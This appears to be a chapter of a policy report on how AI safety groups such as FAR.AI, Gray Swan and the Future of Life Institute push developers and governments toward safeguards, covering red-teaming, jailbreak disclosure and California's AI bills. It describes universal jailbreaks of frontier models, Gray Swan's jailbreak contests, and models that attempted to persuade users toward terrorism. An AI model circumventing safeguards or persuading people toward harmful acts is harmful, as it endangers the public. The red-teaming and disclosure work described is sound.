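An integrated organisation develops its own methods, so it has more to promote than an ordinary conference organiser. Gleave opened the London workshop by arguing that the main obstacle to coordination on AI safety was the lack of a shared standard. His examples of promising tools included layered defences and lie-detecting probes, both of which FAR.AI researches. He called for a standard again on the opening panel in Seoul. FAR.AI's recap of the Seoul workshop presents reliable measurement and enforceable standards as the theme of the whole day. It was published on 28 July, the day before FAR.AI launched its security leaderboard and its own minimum standard for safeguards.

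A reader of the recap could easily mistake the host's position for the consensus of nearly 200 people. Gleave may well be right, though, and other speakers made related arguments. In London, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposed independent organisations to verify that AI systems meet safety standards.

FAR.AI had even more influence over the deception workshop. Chris Cundy, a FAR.AI researcher, opened it by arguing for methods that examine a model's internal activity. FAR.AI made the same case a month later in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). It also drafted the principles, wrote the summary and offered to fund the datasets that participants had ranked highest. A young researcher hoping for a grant or job from FAR.AI has an obvious reason not to criticise the methods it favours.

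One remedy is to let outsiders choose the programme. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* page lists a committee of two academics, Kimin Lee of KAIST in South Korea and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai. But three FAR.AI staff still appeared on stage, and FAR.AI wrote the recap. Having an outsider write the recap would probably do more to separate the host's views from everyone else's.

The host can also invite its critics. In Seoul, Atticus Geiger of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, argued that researchers are wrong to assume that each concept corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal activity. SOLiD's lie detector looks for such a direction. In London, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute warned that research on scheming may be circular.

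Publishing the votes from the deception workshop was another good step, because readers can see where participants rejected the host's draft. FAR.AI could go further by asking an outsider to write the first draft and by keeping the ballots secret. It could also have outside reviewers award some of its grants, and reserve part of the money for people trying to show that its methods don't work.

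## Getting AI developers to adopt safety methods

Workshops can introduce a company's staff to a safety method, but the company still has to decide to use it. Some outside organisations try to influence that decision by working with developers privately, testing models, reporting flaws and advising on fixes. Others compare developers in public to give the weaker ones a reason to catch up. FAR.AI does both. For example, it includes OpenAI in its public ranking and privately tests models that OpenAI provides.

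### From contract to fix

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers sign a non-disclosure agreement before private testing begins. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, either as money or as help with the cost of using its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results.

By default, testers get a model much like the one the public will use. If the question requires it, OpenAI also provides a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. This lets testers distinguish a model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge from one that doesn't have it. Some testers can also read the model's written reasoning.

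The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine testers for GPT-5, including METR, Apollo and two government institutes. FAR.AI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse and the protections of the system as a whole. No tester had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. The tests also finished too late to inform OpenAI's decision to let its staff use the model widely, a problem that embedded assessors are meant to solve.

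FAR.AI found GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models. Its team still bypassed every real-time safeguard, and OpenAI addressed the flaw before release, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. The newsletter doesn't mention whether FAR.AI attacked the repaired version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a fuller account of similar work with the UK AI Security Institute. From May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August, the institute repeatedly attacked prototype safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them in response. The two teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's configuration, correct how it enforced its rules and retrain some of the classifiers that detect misuse. By the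 end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger, and anyone trying to develop a new attack would probably trigger enough warnings to get banned.

This account is better evidence of adoption than FAR.AI's, because the developer describes what it changed and the tester tried again afterwards. But OpenAI wrote it, and a company has an interest in describing a problem it solved. The institute also had help that a nonprofit can't count on. OpenAI let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The government's expertise in national security was one attraction for OpenAI.

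Developers can fix a flaw quickly when it is easy to demonstrate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

Outsiders can also advise without testing a model themselves. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders could afford to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. Over several weeks, the reviewers recommended improvements, and OpenAI then published a list of those it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the rest. A small organisation could do such reviews without a large computing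 budget, and the published list lets others check the reviewers' influence.

### What testers may publish

OpenAI reviews and approves publications based on its private tests. It says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts. Its published sample contract terms treat the testers' own work product as confidential, though testers may use it for non-commercial research if OpenAI approves the publication in writing.

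The terms also cover outputs from any version of a model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. If a tester finds a flaw in an early version and OpenAI fixes it before launch, the public never receives the flawed version, so under this wording the tester still needs permission to describe its outputs. The private work that makes the most difference is therefore the hardest to document. One of the sample agreements lifts most confidentiality after two years, but not for trade secrets.

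AI developers set different terms for outside safety testers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic let testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 publish after a company review that could remove material. Google DeepMind didn't name its outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its testers could publish without approval once the model was released, but the partner it named was an academy under China's industry ministry and so not independent of the state.

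### A benchmark and a fix that didn't last

FAR.AI also influences developers by giving them tests to run. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) measures whether a model will try to talk someone into a harmful belief or act. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model under test talks with a second model playing an ordinary user, while a third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics range from harmless opinions about cake to terrorism and kidnapping.

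APE measures models' willingness to attempt persuasion because their success is much harder to study. Researchers can't ethically try to persuade real people to commit crimes, and simulated people are a poor guide to what real people would believe. A high score therefore shows a gap in a model's safeguards but not how much harm it would cause.

In the first tests, even Claude 4 Opus, a cautious model, tried to persuade the user on about 30% of the most ethically fraught topics. FAR.AI sent its findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google quickly began working on the problem, and the next version of Gemini 2.5 that FAR.AI tested was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts. FAR.AI said its disclosure led to fixes at Google and OpenAI.

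Six months later, the team tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, compared with 35% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its own safety report, Google also found Gemini 3 Pro more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models.

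The researchers then compared successive Gemini Pro releases and found large swings with no overall trend towards refusal. This weakens the earlier evidence of success, because Google may have made a real fix and lost it when it trained the next model, or the first improvement may have been one of the swings. The score also depends on a setting that controls how long the model reasons. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics at the low setting and 25% at the high one, so a company that reported only one figure could mislead readers.

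The case that FAR.AI had influence is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose improvement lasted into later models, but both companies had their own reasons to stop a chatbot from recruiting terrorists. If either confirmed that it runs APE, or an equivalent test, before each release, that would be good evidence of adoption. Regular testing would also prevent the problem that occurred with Gemini, because the company would notice when a new model lost an old fix.

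### Where private reporting breaks down

FAR.AI knows people at most leading developers and still has trouble getting flaws fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to its findings but dispute how serious the flaws are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. An independent researcher may not even reach the right team.

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for flaws involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted, sign an NDA and submit their findings to graders whose criteria they couldn't see. Anthropic's terms barred them from discussing flaws without its agreement, even after it had fixed them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks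 from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 with evidence of a serious flaw involving chemical weapons, he received only an automated reply.

Confidentiality is useful because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can respond would help criminals. People disagree about how long it should last and who else may know. The same jailbreak can work on several companies' models, but under these agreements it may be unclear whether a researcher who has told one developer is free to warn the others.

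Developers also have reasons to play down a report. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a written record of a danger could help someone suing them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain some unanswered reports. Their evidence is indirect, mainly a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's since-withdrawn support for a bill limiting liability. An understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

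The developers' position has some merit. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, argues that outsiders bring independence and special expertise but can't replace internal teams, who know the systems much better. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. But a stricter safeguard may also refuse legitimate requests from doctors or security engineers, so a developer has to judge how serious each flaw is. The problem is that the developer makes this judgement alone, by rules nobody else can see.

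Testing can itself cause accidents. OpenAI has disclosed that models reached the public internet after Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, misconfigured an environment that should have been isolated. Nonprofits that want access to more capable models will have to spend more on containing them.

### Proposals for disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

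- **Narrower NDAs.** These would protect harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.
- **Published criteria for severity.** A specialist should be able to work out whether a flaw qualifies as serious. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a developer that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to count the case in its public statistics.
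- **Reporting all year round.** Current programmes often run for only a month or two and cover a narrow product or threat.
- **Regular sharing between developers.** Companies would exchange data on jailbreaks and how to stop them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement for this, but the public doesn't know how much they use it.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse for reports of flaws. It would grade the reports by one standard, warn every affected developer and relevant government body at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs. Researchers could then publish their findings and collect a bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took to fix its flaws, which would discourage delay.

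Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, though developers can choose whether to engage with it.

A clearinghouse would be a target for spies and criminals because it would hold working attacks. Developers would fund the bounties, so it would need protection against a large contributor that disliked its grades. It would also need a way to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed, since a small variation may get past the new defence. These problems don't rule out the idea. A useful first version could accept only a few kinds of severe flaw and leave the rest to developers.

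A nonprofit can ask for better terms in its own contracts before any of these reforms happen. The most valuable are probably a date after which it may describe its findings, permission to warn other affected developers, and a chance to attack the system again after the fix. It should also ask for a written statement of what the developer changed. An organisation that gives up all of these terms for early access may still make a model safer, but it will have little to show a funder and no way to know whether the fix worked.

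### Turning safeguard strength into a price

Public comparison doesn't need a developer's cooperation, but it does need a measure people can understand. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with its predecessor's, which shows whether they improved but not whether they are better than a competitor's.

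FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the team used automated software to run the same attacks against every model, sending several hundred thousand prompts in total. They counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. In the first round, two of the four models resisted every attack, while finding a universal jailbreak for either of the other two cost less than $300.

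In a simplified model where each attempt costs *c* and a share *p* of attempts produces a universal jailbreak, the expected cost of finding one is *c*/*p*. With invented numbers of $2 per attempt and one success in 50, that is $100.

The calculation is harder when no attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds. If *n* independent attempts all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*, so the expected cost is at least *c* × *n*/3. A tester that spent $6,000 on 3,000 failed attempts could therefore claim only that a jailbreak would cost at least $2,000 to find. The true figure might be $3,000 or $3 million. FAR.AI puts the cost for the two strongest models it tested at more than $14,000, which is also a lower limit and so can't show which of the two is safer.

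FAR.AI warns that its prices apply only to an attacker using FAR.AI's software, and that real experts could probably find more jailbreaks. An attack that works on 70% of harmful requests doesn't count as universal, but it could still be very useful to someone planning a crime. The prices also cover only finding a jailbreak. Once someone shares it, other people can use it for almost nothing until the developer fixes the problem, so a model's safety also depends on how quickly its developer responds. The leaderboard would be more informative if it also ranked developers by that speed.

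### What the Minimal Standard asks

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards specifies a set of common attacks that every frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI built it entirely from defences that at least some developers already use in their products, so a developer can't easily object that the standard is impossible to meet. The standard identifies models that are vulnerable to attacks other developers already stop, but it doesn't certify the rest as secure.

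FAR.AI argues for a shared minimum on the grounds that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try another. Improving the safeguards on the best-protected model may then do little for public safety while a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards remains available. By the same reasoning, the ranking's first version was limited because it covered only four models, all from US companies, and left out Chinese models, many of them open-weight.

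Basing the standard on current practice makes it realistic but limits it to what developers already do, so it would not cover a threat they all neglected. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve. It also kept some of its attacks secret, which makes it harder for a developer to pass by preparing only for the published test.

A government could require its suppliers to meet a safety standard, or use the standard to decide which models to examine more closely. Without such a buyer or regulator, developers will meet the standard only if they worry more about the embarrassment of a bad result than about the cost of better safeguards and the legitimate requests those safeguards might block.

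### Grading whole companies

The best-known public ranking is of companies, not individual models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has graded developers since 2024. Its latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to the protection of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence, give each company a letter grade in each area and explain their reasons. The institute averages the grades and keeps individual reviewers' marks confidential.

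Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute wants the grades to create reputational pressure to counter the commercial pressure to neglect safety. It also gives each company a list of improvements to make.

The index can cover things that no attack on a model would reveal, such as whether executives can overrule the safety team. But each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators, so another panel might produce different grades. Some indicators also reward disclosure more than safe behaviour, such as whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did.

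### Do developers change after a ranking?

The index has produced some evidence so far, most of it discouraging. Of the eight companies graded in the latest two editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. These comparisons are approximate because the institute added two indicators, on harmful incidents and military use.

Meta is the company most likely to have responded to the ranking. Its grade rose from D to D+, and it moved from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI fell below it. Reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that companies were updating these frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so Meta may have responded to the ranking, the law or both.

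xAI shows that a published document can be a poor sign of changed practice. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, praised the company for setting numerical limits in its safety framework, but added that the framework didn't explain what would happen if a model exceeded them. In the next edition xAI fell from a D to a failing grade, with reviewers finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

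Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the most closely watched companies, have also all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had replaced it. The companies might have retreated further without the index, but its top grade was only a C+, so the leader faced little pressure from its competitors' grades.

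The index has had more success in getting companies to answer questions, which is a real change but a smaller one than making their models safer. In an earlier survey, for example, xAI revealed that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, which were completed before its staff began using the model widely. It didn't name the testers, so outsiders couldn't check the quality of the work.

Government pressure produced a faster response in June 2026. The US government had Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, reportedly because of a jailbreak related to hacking. Anthropic then opened a channel where anyone could report such flaws without signing an NDA. When it released the model again, it also published a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, developed with other companies. Its channel for flaws involving biological and chemical weapons remained much more restrictive.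 Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that stronger outside pressure explains the difference, since biological and chemical threats are at least as serious.

FAR.AI could stagger publication to find out whether its ranking leads developers to improve their models. It might test ten models, report every flaw privately to the model's developer, publish the results for five models chosen at random, and wait six months before publishing the rest. If the five published models improved much more than the others, publicity would be the likely reason. A trial of ten models would give only a rough answer, and FAR.AI would have to publish sooner if an unpublished flaw put people in immediate danger. Even so, a small trial would be more informative than seeing a developer improve its model and assuming the ranking was the cause.

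### Taking research to market at Gray Swan

Researchers can also found a company to sell their method, as Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou did with Gray Swan. They had studied at Carnegie Mellon University how to attack AI models and defend them, and had helped develop the circuit breakers described earlier as CAIS research. Gray Swan's *Systems online* (2024) announced the company's public launch in July 2024 and its plan to sell tools for assessing and protecting AI systems.

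Gray Swan's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also runs the Arena, a public website where people compete for prizes by trying to make AI models break their rules. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported on the company's largest competition, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. For more sensitive work, it runs private contests in which vetted participants sign NDAs and may attack models that have no safeguards.

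The public contests also improve the product. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers an automated attacker trained on strategies from the Arena. Developers can use it to measure how much effort it takes to make a model misbehave, and compare the result with earlier versions or competitors' models. FAR.AI measures something similar, but Gray Swan's customers pay for the results and can keep them private.

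| | FAR.AI's leaderboard | Future of Life Institute's index | Gray Swan's private comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Cost of getting past a model's safeguards | A company's safety practices | Effort needed to make a model break its rules |
| Who sees the result | The public | The public | The customer |
| Why a developer might act | Embarrassment, or a buyer's requirements | Embarrassment | It wants to fix the model before release |
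| How to score better without being much safer | Defend only against the attacks in the test | Publish more documents | Prepare only for Gray Swan's attacker |

Selling a service removes one common obstacle to adoption, because a paying customer has already decided that it needs help. The researchers who know a method best can also adapt it to the customer's systems. Fredrikson told Kahn that leading models had become much more robust since the Arena opened in September 2024, when a skilled contestant could usually defeat any of them within about a day. The developers' own spending contributed to this, and Gray Swan may have too.

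The Arena also does some field-building. Its online community has about 15,000 people, and the best performer in the original contests was a Melbourne lawyer. Attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has responded with beginner exercises, training certificates and a chance for the best contestants to do paid testing.

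Customers pay most readily to prevent flaws that would hurt them, as with Apollo's Watcher. Protection against biological weapons mainly benefits other people, so a developer will buy it only if it cares about them, its reputation or the law. The public also learns less from a private test than from a published one. A research team might therefore do well to sell the work customers want and find a donor for the rest, though it would then have to decide whether it can also rank the clients that pay it for testing.

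### Telling adoption from its appearance

A safety organisation can collect many signs of influence without changing any model. SOLiD, for example, has a conference paper, but no developer is known to use it. The British government includes *APE* in a public library of tests, which makes the benchmark easy for anyone to run but doesn't show that any developer runs it.

Meetings and company logos are even weaker evidence of adoption, since a developer can attend an event or list a partner with almost no effort. Evidence is stronger when it would have been hard to produce unless the developer had changed its work.

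| Evidence | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Others can run the method | *APE* in the British government's library | Whether any developer uses it |
| A list of a model's testers includes the organisation | FAR.AI and GPT-5 | Whether the tests changed anything |
| The tester reports a fix | FAR.AI's flaw in GPT-5 | Whether the fix withstood another attack |
| The developer publishes what it changed | OpenAI's response to the review of gpt-oss | How much safer the change made the model |
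| The tester attacks the repaired system | The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI | Whether the next model will keep the fix |
| The tester repeats the test on later models | Kowal and colleagues' second study | How much of any improvement the tester caused |

Public evidence can also understate an organisation's influence. A developer may use the organisation's method without saying so, either to protect a trade secret or to avoid telling attackers how its defences work. The organisation could then ask the developer to confirm confidentially to a funder or an independent reviewer that it uses the method.

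The organisation should keep a separate record for each flaw, with the date it was reported, how severe the developer considers it, the date and nature of the fix, and the result of a second test. The record should stay open until at least one later model has passed the same test. By that standard, FAR.AI would have closed its persuasion records for Anthropic and OpenAI and reopened the one for Google.

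## Turning technical results into policy

A public ranking can only encourage the use of a safety method, but a government can require it, so an organisation with a useful method may want it included in a law or a regulator's rules. Some ways of pursuing this commit the organisation much more than others. Answering an official's question may take a few hours and require no political position. Hosting officials, working for a regulator under contract and proposing a standard each tie the organisation more closely to a particular result. Lobbying for a bill creates opponents, and a public campaign usually creates more.

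### Advising and hosting officials

Sometimes a single researcher gives the advice. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Mantas Mazeika of CAIS to a 60-member scientific panel, according to CAIS (2026). The panel advises the EU's AI Office and national authorities on how to test general-purpose models and which ones need closer supervision. Mazeika was the lead author of HarmBench, a safety test, so he can advise officials from experience on how far to trust such tests.

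FAR.AI reaches US officials mainly through a yearly conference in Washington, Technical Innovations for AI Policy. *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025) describes the first, which more than 150 people attended. More than 200 came in March 2026. FAR.AI organised both with the think tanks RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. These partners make it harder for either party to dismiss the event as the other side's.

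Gleave (2025), in *Day 1 Opening Remarks*, argued that AI policy looks like a choice between innovation and safety mainly because regulators lack technical tools. He compared this to air pollution. Banning coal plants would have badly damaged the economy, but once engineers had standard ways to measure emissions, the government could set a cap and let each plant decide how to meet it. A plant could fit filters, run only at times of peak demand or buy permits from another plant.

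Gleave said AI policy needs two tools. The first is a secure place to test models for knowledge of weapons. Many of the best test questions are classified, so experts can't send them to a company's model over the public internet, and the company won't hand over the model. A trusted third party could hold both the questions and the model. The second tool is a chip that reports its location. Gleave cited an estimate that smugglers had taken more than 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips into China in a year, despite export controls that rely on paperwork.

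Representative Bill Foster promoted location tracking at the 2025 conference. By the time he returned in 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed a bill on it, the Chip Security Act, almost unanimously. But Foster was already working on legislation before he spoke in 2025, so FAR.AI can't claim much of the credit.

Several speakers in 2026 warned officials about weak evidence. According to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University gave the example of an AI agent that screens people for benefits and scores 90% on a test. Once she allowed for uncertainty, its real accuracy could be from 72% to 100%. A government that required 85% accuracy couldn't tell from that score whether the agent qualified.

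Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI presented its persuasion tests, including a new result that Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never complied with the extreme requests that Gemini 3 Pro had usually accepted. Google had therefore fixed the flaw again, and Pelrine asked whether companies could catch such failures before release. A conference lets a technical organisation present such findings directly to legislators.

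### Research for a regulator

In February 2026 the EU's AI Office chose FAR.AI to lead a three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) sets out four tasks:

- **Risk models.** Workshops with the AI Office will work out how AI could contribute to an attack, and which test results should cause concern.
- **Tests.** The team will fit existing tests into this framework and standardise how to report their results.
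- **Attacks on safeguards.** It will measure how much a model could help someone who is trying to misuse it.
- **Monitoring.** It will brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and protective measures.

FAR.AI's partners are SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling, and SecureBio, which studies biological threats. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. SecureBio will adapt its existing virology test, write new tests to fill gaps and compare models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio already had a similar contract with the US government. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on a separate project in the same tender, where it will test whether models manipulate people.

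The list of partners shows the limits of doing everything in-house. FAR.AI knows how to attack a model's safeguards but would need years to build SecureBio's knowledge of viruses. The contract gave it access to that knowledge without a merger.

FAR.AI did not announce the contract's value. The whole tender, which the Commission divided into six projects, was worth about €9 million (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). If each project received an equal amount, the six organisations on this contract would share €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. The actual division may be quite different, but the contract is probably small compared with the $30 million FAR.AI raised from donors.

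The project's main attraction is influence. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the AI Office can evaluate models to check that they comply with the law, and the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. A bad result in this project could therefore help to keep a model off the European market, a more serious consequence for a developer than the embarrassment of a bad result on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

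The Commission wants new tests that only it can see, which makes sense because developers could otherwise prepare their models for them. But outside researchers won't be able to check those tests for mistakes, and FAR.AI may be unable to show donors its most important work. FAR.AI will also be testing companies' models for a regulator while doing the same for some of those companies.

### Writing the standard that a law refers to

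A law on AI usually states a general duty and leaves the details to a technical standard, so whoever writes the standard decides much of what companies have to do.

The EU tried two ways of writing the details for its AI Act. The formal standards bodies began in 2021 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By March 2026 there were proposals to delay some of the law's duties until late 2027. A separate group with expert chairs began the code of practice for general-purpose models in September 2024. The Commission confirmed the code as adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties it covers took effect.

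At FAR.AI's 2026 conference, Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab compared formal standards with the code and said that formal standards need broad agreement and tend to be slower. Many participants also have a reason to prefer the weakest version or the slowest process. A small nonprofit can contribute more when a few experts draft the text over several months, as with the code, than when a committee meets for years.

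FAR.AI avoided both kinds of process by publishing its Minimal Standard for Safeguards itself, which was quicker still but left the standard voluntary.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The best-documented attempt by a safety organisation to pass a law is SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means they promoted the bill and helped shape it: the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice.

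The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test whether a model could cause critical harm, such as an attack on infrastructure, and to put safeguards in place. It would also have protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster. The State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

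Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Some critics also alleged that Hendrycks of CAIS stood to profit from it. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, answered with a public campaign. Their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), reports more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and lists over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several unions and 180 artists as supporters.

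Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict rules to a large model even when it was used for harmless tasks. He wanted a law based more firmly on evidence. Wiener replied that he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to change the bill.

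Newsom then set up a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) calls it the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems. The table's account of SB 53 comes from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

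| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those costing over $100 million to train | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Test for critical harm and put safeguards in place | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model |
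| Supervision | A new state board for frontier models | Developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but only employees who work on these risks |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes, if the state funds it |

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safety measures and mainly requires it to be open and truthful about them. Before passing the bill, legislators weakened it further by removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the new maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

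Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 can't fully explain why he accepted its successor, SB 53, because that bill also selects models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53's lighter duties and the report from his own experts probably mattered more. By August 2025, even Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the White House, gave the new bill about a 75% chance of becoming law, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

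New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators restored some of the provisions her rewrite had removed, and that she signed the act in December on the understanding that they would amend it the next year. The final version, signed in March 2026, largely matches California's law. From January 2027 it will require developers to publish how they manage risks and to report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026).

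The defeat of SB 1047 led fairly directly to a law in California, and New York then copied much of its text. This influence is easier to trace than that of most safety work, although California might have regulated AI eventually without the first bill. Both laws impose a duty to disclose rather than the duty to prevent harm that SB 1047's sponsors had wanted.

### What US tax law counts as lobbying

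A US charity can do far more policy work than many researchers assume, because tax law defines lobbying narrowly. The IRS, the US tax authority, treats attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, and legislation includes bills in Congress, state laws, local ordinances and ballot measures. Attempts to influence decisions by executive agencies, regulators and courts don't count.

A message to a legislator is "direct lobbying" only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Specific legislation includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet. A message to the public is "grassroots lobbying" if it does both and also encourages people to act, for instance by giving them a legislator's phone number.

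The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) describes two exceptions that matter to technical organisations. The first covers nonpartisan research. A study may even conclude that a bill should pass, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion and doesn't urge them to contact legislators. The second covers technical advice that a government body or committee has requested in writing.

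The regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, give the example of an organisation that writes a safety code for electrical wiring. Several states have made the code law, but writing and publishing it is not lobbying, because its main purpose is to make wiring safer. Only the cost of asking legislators to enact it counts as lobbying. The same reasoning should apply to a safety standard for AI models. The table applies these rules to typical work by an AI safety charity.

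| Activity | Is it lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Giving a committee the technical advice it requested in writing | No |
| Testing models for a regulator, or sending an agency draft rules for a law already in force | No |
| Holding a conference on chip tracking without taking a view on any bill | No |
| Publishing a safety standard | No |
| Asking legislators to make that standard law | Yes, direct |
| Volunteering testimony against a bill | Yes, direct |
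| Answering a question from one senator's office by supporting a bill | Yes, direct, unless the answer is a full and fair analysis |
| Asking newsletter readers to write to their senators about a bill | Yes, grassroots |

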